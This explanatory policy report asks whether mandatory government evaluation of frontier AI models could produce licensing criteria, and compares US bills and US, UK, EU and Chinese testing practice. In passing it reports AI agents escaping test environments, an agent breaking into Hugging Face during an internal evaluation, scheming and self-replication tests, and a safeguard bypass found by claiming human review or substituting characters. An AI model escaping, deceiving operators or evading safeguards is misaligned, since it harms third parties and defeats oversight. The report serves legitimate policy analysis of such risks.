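# Can Compulsory Government Testing of AI Models Produce Workable Licensing Criteria?

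## What is compulsory testing without approval power, and what must a licensing criterion contain?

Members of the US Congress have proposed compulsory government testing of AI models in several bills. A company that builds a very capable model would have to give a public agency access to it, and the agency's staff would run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might try to get the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, or set it to break into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. The bills target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

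The bills differ over what happens after testing. Some would let the government hold a model back. Others would require the test but leave the release decision to the developer, in the hope that the government can use a few years of results to decide what rules to write. Drug and chemical regulators have also had to write rules from company data, with mixed success. How well this approach could work for AI depends first on what a testing law allows the government to do and what a rule for refusing permission must contain.

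### What the state may do with a bad result

If a government tester finds that a new model gives an amateur effective help with a dangerous pathogen, what is the government allowed to do?

If the law requires a licence (also called an approval), the developer may not release the model until the regulator grants permission. The regulator may refuse on grounds stated in the law, and if it does not respond, the model stays off the market. Most countries treat new medicines this way.

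If the law requires only notification, the developer tells the regulator about the product, waits for a set period and may then sell it unless the regulator steps in. To stop the sale, the regulator has to find grounds and act before the period ends.

Under an access-only mandate, the developer must hand over the model for testing, but the testing law does not let the government refuse release because of what the testers find. The agency can record its findings, send them to the developer and report to the legislature, but it needs some other law to stop the release.

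A government under an access-only mandate can act under other laws when a test goes badly. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and AI policy experts objected to ad hoc executive action. Under an access-only mandate, the government still lacks a power tied to the test result, with grounds that a developer could read in advance.

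Congress has also considered bills that would give the government stronger powers. The now-defunct *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, as the archive AGORA summarises it, would have set up a federal office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited developers from deploying risky ones. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, regardless of earlier test results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

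### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The clearest example of an access-only mandate is the U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced on 29 September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to open an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data from testing on which to base later regulatory decisions.

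The programme would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which 100,000 chips each sustaining 10^15 operations a second would reach in between eleven and twelve days. This threshold does not measure danger, and it would be hard to change because any new definition the Secretary of Energy proposes takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. As training methods improve, a model could reach the same ability with fewer operations and fall outside the programme, leaving a gap in the test data where a future regulator might most want evidence. The sponsors evidently saw this problem, since they direct the Secretary to propose governance strategies that allow for gains in algorithmic efficiency.

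A covered developer must take part in the programme and must provide, on request, what the department needs to carry it out, including the system's code, training data, weights (the numbers set during training), interface engine, and detailed information about its training and architecture. Testers with the weights, unlike outsiders who can only type questions, can train the model further, remove its refusals and see what it can do without them.

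Nobody may deploy a covered system unless they comply with the duty to take part and hand over materials. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise give access to the system outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. The fine for violating either the duty or the ban is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum, so a year of violations would cost at least $365 million.

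The bill prohibits release only when a developer does not take part in testing, so it does not create a licence. A model that does very badly in every test can be released as freely as one that does well, provided its developer cooperated. In the pathogen example, the department would owe the developer a formal report identifying the risk. It would also develop recommended containment protocols and mitigation strategies and include the finding in what it told Congress, but the developer could still release the model.

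The department would still have some informal leverage, because the bill sets no time limit on a test and does not define what taking part involves. An official could delay a release for weeks without ever refusing it by repeatedly asking for more material, since a developer with an unanswered request is arguably out of compliance. A court might object to the delay, but the developer would have no statutory deadline to cite.

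The bill addresses licensing through a report to Congress. Within 360 days of enactment the Secretary must submit a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. On a plain reading, the plan must recommend "evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures", all informed by the test data. The Secretary must update it at least once a year, and the programme ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it. If the department used its full 90 days to set up, it would have only 270 days to obtain models, test them, interpret the results and write licensing proposals. *Review* (2025), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill provides no new funding. The plan would not be binding, so Congress would have to pass a second law before any agency could refuse a licence, and the agency would then have to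 turn that law into rules.

Supporters and opponents both expect the bill to lead to further oversight. The review on Chemical Facility Security News concedes that the bill gives the department no power of regulatory oversight, but calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and penalties "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, welcomes that prospect. It argues that the programme would prove that mandatory evaluation is possible, build technical skill inside government and start a process of oversight that later laws could extend. Neither prediction settles whether the data would be good enough to use for regulation.

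MIRI's main complaint is about timing. It wants developers to disclose before training begins and before they use a system internally. The department could perhaps request materials before training, because a person becomes a covered developer on taking steps to start a training run. But nothing in the bill obliges a developer to announce the run, so the department would first have to learn of it. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The breach began during an internal evaluation with an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Roll Call reporting cited by Broadband Breakfast, so a ban on deployment would not have covered it.

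A second bill, the ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced in 2026, applies the same design to nuclear risks alone. It would have the Energy Department's National Laboratories test advanced systems for these risks, including whether a model can produce sensitive nuclear information. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, it would cover companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. As in S. 2938, access would be compulsory, the department would report to Congress each year, and the programme would last seven years.

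### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to be able to act on what it finds. When President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up voluntary reviews, Gottheimer complained in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the arrangement "lacks real teeth". He responded with the American AI Security Act. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* covered the announcement in September, and he formally introduced the bill with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026.

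MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers federal technology, describes how the testing would work. The Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Before first releasing a model, or releasing a substantially modified version, the developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could then generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model.

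That default makes the scheme closer to notification than to a licence, since the agency cannot block a model by doing nothing. But a bad test result has consequences it would not have under S. 2938. For example, if the NSA found that a model could write working attacks on water-treatment software and recommended that the developer block such requests, the developer would generally have to do so before going to market.

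Under S. 2938, the government would collect test results for years, and a later Congress would have to grant any power to refuse a model. The American AI Security Act would attach consequences from the first review, before a body of results existed. Unless the Commerce regulations spelled out the NSA's requirements, the first developers reviewed would learn them only when its recommendations arrived. Collecting results first gives a regulator evidence on which to base its rules, but it leaves the government unable to refuse frontier models for several years. Acting first avoids that gap but relies on expert judgement of one model at a time.

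Collecting test results before regulators have approval power has another drawback. When a test result can keep a product off the market, the company has a strong reason to challenge a wrong method, a faulty run or a careless reading of the numbers, and those challenges expose weak measurements. Under an access-only mandate, a poor result has no immediate consequences for the developer, so flaws in the tests may survive until a regulator tries to use the results to refuse a licence. On the other hand, a developer with less to lose may cooperate more freely. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be stronger.

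Neither bill has become law. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the last action on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. In September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Axios). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its pre-election recess, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The American AI Security Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees less than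 eight weeks before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The next Congress may be friendlier, since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected as caucus chair, is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act. Under the text her office published, the government would license the organisations that assess developers, not the models themselves.

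### What a licensing criterion contains

Any of these bills could produce many test results, but those results would not yet amount to a licensing criterion. A simpler example than AI helps show why. Suppose a transport ministry requires every carmaker to lend it one car of each new model, and ministry engineers measure each car's stopping distance. In this invented case, Car A stops in 40 metres from 100 km/h on a dry road, Car B in 46 metres from 110 km/h on a dry road, and Car C in 52 metres from 100 km/h in the rain.

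Car B brakes better than car A, even though car A's result looks best. At a given braking force, the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, *d = v²/2a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the rate of deceleration. From 100 km/h, car B would have needed about 46 × (100/110)² = 38 metres. The ministry cannot compare car C with the others unless somebody measured how slippery the road was, so it cannot rank the three cars from these numbers, even though all three are accurate.

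So the ministry requires every car to be tested fully loaded, at 100 km/h, on a dry and level road. After two hundred cars, it has comparable stopping distances ranging from 36 to 58 metres, but still no rule, because the results don't show which distances are dangerous. To set a limit of 50 metres, the ministry needs to know how many more crashes a longer stopping distance causes, which a brake test can't measure, and decide how many are too many.

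A pass mark alone is not a complete licensing criterion. Suppose a car must stop within 50 metres, and its six test stops measure 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 and 53 metres. It passes if its best stop counts, but fails by half a metre if the average counts. The criterion must therefore specify in advance how many stops the car makes, which of them count, and whether the carmaker may run the test or must use an approved laboratory. It must also specify whether a car that fails is barred from sale, may be repaired and retested, or must carry a warning on the windscreen.

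Once the ministry has made all those choices, it can state the criterion in one sentence. A fully loaded car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 50 metres on a dry, level road in each of six tests at an approved laboratory, and a model that fails may not go on sale until it passes. This criterion has five parts: the quantity measured, the method, the threshold, the evidence rule and the consequence. The table compares the two AI bills with it, relying on MeriTalk's description of the American AI Security Act.

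| Part | Braking rule | S. 2938 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Stopping distance | Likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" | Capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Method | 100 km/h, full load, dry and level road | "Standardized and classified" tests that the department designs | NSA review of 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
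| Threshold | 50 metres | None for results; 10^26 operations decides only which systems the programme covers | NSA recommendations on the model |
| Evidence rule | Each of six stops, at an approved laboratory | None; the department requests materials as needed | Access to the model, plus information on training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| Consequence | No sale until the car passes | A report to the developer; release may go ahead | Release generally waits until the developer carries out the recommendations |

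The blanks in the S. 2938 column are deliberate, since its sponsors want the programme to help fill them. The first row is filled in, but not everything in it can be tested. It defines an adverse AI incident as a loss-of-control scenario, a risk of weaponisation by an adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, scheming (deception of the people in charge), an attempt at any of the listed incidents, or "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A laboratory can test whether a model deceives its operators, but not whether it will erode the labour market, because that depends on who buys the model and what they do with it.

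Loss of control, by contrast, is defined so broadly that it is too easy to find. The definition covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, includes a chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500. The last item on the list mentions harm to humanity, and a sensible official or judge might apply that condition to the other items. Even so, two teams could test the same model and report very different rates if one counted every disobeyed instruction and the other counted only dangerous cases. The ATOMIC Act starts with something easier to assess, because weapons scientists know how to judge whether a model gives out sensitive nuclear information.

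The threshold will be harder to set than it was for brakes, because a ministry can look up crashes, but no one has a long record of mass-casualty attacks sorted by how well the attacker's AI model had scored on a test. A regulator would have to infer the danger from a score, using assumptions about who the attackers are, what they already know and how much the model adds. S. 2938 would give the Energy Department plenty of scores, but the argument connecting them to danger would have to come from somewhere else.

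### Workable and defensible

A criterion can have all five parts and still be a bad one. Two tests show whether it would serve for licensing.

A criterion is workable if developers can predict their results before they apply, and if two competent testers examining the same model would reach the same answer. Both conditions are matters of degree. If two approved laboratories can differ by up to 4 metres when they measure the same car against the 50-metre limit, a car that records 46 metres or less at one will pass at both, and a car that records more than 54 will fail at both. For cars in between, the result can depend on which laboratory the carmaker chooses. If most cars fall in that range, passing is largely a matter of chance, however carefully each laboratory works. To predict the result, the carmaker must also be able to run the test itself, which it cannot do if the ministry keeps the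 method secret.

A criterion is defensible if a court would uphold a refusal based on it. Judges do not need to agree that 50 metres is the ideal limit. But a carmaker that has lost a season's sales will ask why the limit is not 55, whether the law let the ministry set one, and why a rival's car with similar brakes was approved. The ministry needs to be able to support its answers from its own records.

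A rule can be workable but hard to defend, or the reverse. "No licence for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations" would be quite workable, because developers know roughly how much computing they have used and two accountants with the same logs should agree. But a regulator would struggle to explain why a model is dangerous at that number and safe just below it. Few judges would quarrel with the aim of "No licence for any model that poses an unacceptable risk of catastrophe", but a developer could not tell from the wording whether its next model would pass, and two testers could disagree about it in good faith.

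## What have government tests of AI models produced so far?

No government has yet run a programme like the one in S. 2938, but public officials have been testing AI models since 2023. The American and British institutes test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, with the developers' consent. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to models. China requires companies to test chatbots before offering them to the public, and is the only one of these jurisdictions that sets pass marks.

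### United States: voluntary tests, few public results

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, none of them legally required to take part.

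The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. CAISI's announcement does not mention weights or training data, which S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand.

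By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. The public has learned little about what the testers found. In one example from the trade press, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI's work with Anthropic showed a user could get past the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that human review had already taken place, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses.

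A finding like that helps the developer straight away, but it would not help a regulator set a pass mark, because it shows only that a weakness existed. The regulator would also want to know how long the testers took to find it and whether they tried the same techniques on the other four developers' models.

CAISI's fullest public results concern a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, so CAISI could run it on rented cloud hardware without an agreement. The testers used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They combined the results with a statistical method that examiners developed for scoring students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that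 the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the chance is 50%. The method lets CAISI place models on a single scale, on which every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on that scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the method predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Overall, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models.

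DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. They differed from CAISI's mostly because the two ran different tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult hacking challenges it scored 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%, and on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek scored badly on them. If a licence had depended on the score, the choice of tests could have changed the model's apparent progress by about six months.

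CAISI did the technical work carefully. It gave the models the same budgets and supporting software, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. But it measured the models' relative ability, and a regulator deciding on a licence needs to know how dangerous a model is. The hacking result comes closest to a national security concern, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from a subset of the challenges. It did not suggest what hacking score would be too high, or set a pass mark for any other test.

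CAISI's published evaluations also vary in scope. Its 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models covered security weaknesses and censorship. The 2026 evaluation covers only capability and cost, so readers cannot tell from it whether the security problems got better or worse.

CAISI's findings are also not binding. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department imposed the June 2026 export controls, but the results had little influence on the decision, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. By November it had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the unit had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.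 All the unit's published evaluations predate the name change.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second voluntary route. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

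Those 30 days are counted back from when the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", not from public release. The order calls for the government to help select these partners, who would use early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. If a developer planned to give a new model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government's window would run from 30 January to 1 March. The developer would then have another month before public release to fix a problem, if it chose to.

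The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit, so an agency cannot use the order as its legal basis for refusing a release. Congress could still pass a licensing law, which would override the order.

The order's threshold is better than the one in S. 2938 in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do rather than how many operations were used to train it. But crossing it only makes the developer eligible to volunteer for testing, and does not mean the model has failed a test. Outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is set at a sensible level. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics.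 The text was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

### United Kingdom: a long record, pooled for publication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement and has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The funding estimates differ because Transformer includes a temporary loan in CAISI's money this year, while the Associated Press counts only the annual $10 million.

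AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that, before that report, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, which can act on them. Developers have published some of them. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

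AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 and covers models released up to October 2025. In addition to using benchmarks, AISI's testers set models to work on practice computer networks, hired specialists to attack the safeguards, and ran studies in which people attempted a task with or without a model's help. Unless AISI notes otherwise, the testers ran each task ten times per model.

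Models completed just over 10% of the cyber tasks AISI rates as apprentice-level in early 2024, and half by 2025. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had no evidence at that point that any model had spontaneously tried to copy itself. These capabilities could matter for safety, but a 60% success rate on simplified tests is not a measure of how likely a model is to escape from a real company.

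AISI's study of biology protocols comes closer to measuring danger. AISI asked people without scientific training to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Some had help from frontier models and others had only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have, with an interval of 41% to 66%.

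AISI scored the protocols in its tests of models on a ten-point scale. A protocol below five lacked at least one essential component, so it could not work. AISI then checked the scores by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. A licensing threshold needs this sort of evidence, since the cut-off of five separates protocols that could work from those that could not. The scores still fall well short of measuring an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The study does not show how many of the people who wrote a good protocol could have carried it out.

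AISI also measured the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the effort differed by a factor of 40. The testers eventually found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. A rule requiring models to have no known vulnerabilities would therefore have kept all these systems off the market, so a workable rule would have to specify how much effort safeguards must withstand.

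A regulator could not set that figure, or any other, from the trends report. AISI aimed to show the direction of progress and chose not to compare particular models or developers. Many of its charts plot only the best score so far and leave out lower scores. If the leading model scores 60%, a reader cannot tell whether the next developer's model scores 58% or 12%. AISI also keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private to prevent misuse, and it acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do at their best. Its internal records must be far richer, and a licensing authority with access to them would start from a much better position than one relying on the public report.

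### European Union: strong powers, no announced evaluation

The EU's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior permission, but it imposes duties on them that the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. *Article 92*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, allows the Commission to evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when its documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. In the Act, systemic risks are those that come with the most capable models and could do significant harm across the EU, for example to public health or security.

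The European Commission can obtain more than CAISI's announced agreements mention. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and any level of access the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers ask. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, but it must consider whether they had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

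Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

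This gives the Commission a power that S. 2938 would not give the Energy Department, though that power falls short of licensing. "Serious and substantiated concern" is as vague as "unacceptable risk" in the earlier example. The Commission could make the phrase more precise by explaining, in a series of decisions, why particular results were serious enough, but it would first have to evaluate some models.

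The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, has started by requesting information from developers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Some covered safety, security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. A larger group, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

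On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained at a meeting in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the developers were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. If so, even an honest answer to a request for information may omit the facts a regulator most needs, which strengthens the case for hands-on testing.

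The European Commission is preparing to test AI models. By September it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has few staff for this work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Basic questions about method are also open. On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer for an extended period (European Commission, *Call for participants*). The topics included what qualifications these evaluators should have, what they should be able to see and how much they should be free to publish.

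The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, but its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" so far. Formal proceedings would not necessarily lead to a test either, because the Commission could prove a breach of the Act from the companies' own documents and fine them without running the model.

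### China: pass marks for content

China has had a compulsory filing system for generative AI since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The Chinese term translates as "filing", but the regulator must accept the filing before the service can launch, so in practice the system resembles a licence more than a notification.

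At first, companies in China had to assess their models but had no official pass mark. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set one in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It specifies how companies should carry out the assessment that goes with the filing. GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, turned the document into a recommended national standard with the same basic design.

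TC260-003 contains two tests of a model's output. For the first, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, from which it draws at least 1,000 at random. Human reviewers, keyword filters and an automated classifier each check the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable under each check.

The second test concerns refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then samples at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and culture, so refusing to discuss these subjects counts against the model.

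Training data must also meet pass marks. Human reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. Keyword filters or classifiers must then check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

Most of the testing under TC260-003 concerns the content that models produce. Eight of the 31 risks fall under violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to overthrow the political system and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern business misconduct and the rights of individuals, such as privacy. TC260-003 also urges developers to watch for models that can deceive people or replicate themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for those dangers.

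TC260-003 does not explain why the pass rate for answers is 90%. The committee had published a draft for comment in October 2023 and could in principle have looked at the models that companies had already filed, but the document does not cite any such results as the basis for its percentages. The percentages look like the committee's judgement of what was strict enough but still achievable.

With 1,000 randomly drawn questions, chance alone moves a model's score by about two percentage points in either direction. A model that would give acceptable answers to 93% of all the questions will almost always pass, and one at 87% will almost always fail. Between those rates, chance affects the result, as it did for cars close to the 50-metre limit, but the range is fairly narrow for a first attempt at a standard.

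But the averages can hide a serious failure. For the politically sensitive and discriminatory risks, a bank of 2,000 needs only 50 questions on each, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 on each. A model could get all 25 questions on one risk wrong and still score 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch the failure either. If a company included only the minimum of 20 questions on that risk, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 when it should have refused could still score 96%. Averaging may be reasonable for a chatbot that occasionally says something rude, but a regulator worried about pathogens would want a separate pass mark for each risk.

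Companies also write their own question banks within these limits, and they may run the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. One company's 92% may therefore come from easier questions than another's 91%. Officials can partly correct for this by questioning the model themselves during the filing process. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed filing, 302 by the end of 2024, but not their scores, so outsiders cannot tell by how much a service passed.

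### The record against the five parts

China's rule is the only one with an entry for all five parts of a licensing criterion. That was easier because the committee picked something reviewers can judge by reading a model's answers, and it set the pass marks without having to show how much harm a lower one would cause. CAISI and AISI study the dangers the American bills address, for which it is much harder to set a pass mark without showing this. Neither has set a score above which a model should stay off the market. The Commission can take a model off the market but has not yet decided what it would measure.

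| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory when the Commission asks | Compulsory before public launch |
| What comes out | Private findings; public scores and comparisons for DeepSeek | Private findings; pooled trends | No announced evaluations yet | Pass or fail |
| Quantity measured | Cyber and other national security capabilities; general ability | Dangerous capabilities; effort needed to defeat safeguards | Compliance or systemic risk, with no set measure | Share of acceptable answers and correct refusals |
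| Method | Published for DeepSeek; classified under the June order | Described in outline; high-risk tasks private | For the Commission to choose in each case | Random samples from the company's own question banks |
| Threshold | None for release; a classified one decides which models the June order covers | None for release | "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | At least 90% acceptable answers; at least 95% refusals where required and at most 5% elsewhere |
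| Evidence rule | None for release | None for release; usually ten runs per task | Access terms set case by case | At least 1,000 questions, plus 300 from each refusal bank |
| Consequence | None from the test itself | None from the test itself | Possible mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No public launch without a completed filing |

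## How did drug regulators get from filed data to approval standards?

Outside China, the governments that test AI models have results but no pass marks. American drug regulators once had a similar problem. From 1938 to 1962, companies sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on their new medicines, although no law or regulation defined a good study. By 1970 the agency had a written standard of proof and had used it to order a popular drug off the market. This is an encouraging precedent for collecting AI test results first and writing licensing criteria later if the old files made the standard possible, but a much weaker one if the standard came from somewhere else.

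### Safety files, 1938 to 1962

In 1937, an elixir of the drug sulfanilamide killed 107 people. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which for the first time required manufacturers to present evidence of safety before selling a new drug (Mintz, 1969, *FDA and Panalba*).

Under the law as the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), a company's new-drug application took effect automatically after a set period unless the FDA refused it. To refuse, the agency had to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing, and then find that the evidence did not show the drug to be safe. It could also suspend an application later if new evidence suggested the drug was dangerous. A drug that qualified experts generally recognised as safe did not count as "new" and needed no application.

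Like the American AI Security Act, the 1938 law was closer to a notification requirement than to a licensing system. But an FDA reviewer in 1950 could stop a drug based on its file, while an Energy Department tester could not stop an AI model under S. 2938.

That power gave the reviewer influence over which studies companies ran, because a company that wanted to sell its drug had good reason to do what the reviewer requested. The 1938 law did not specify which tests companies had to run. According to an FDA history of clinical trials, officials could therefore block a drug formally or delay it by requiring more data, and they had some room to negotiate study requirements with companies and the medical profession.

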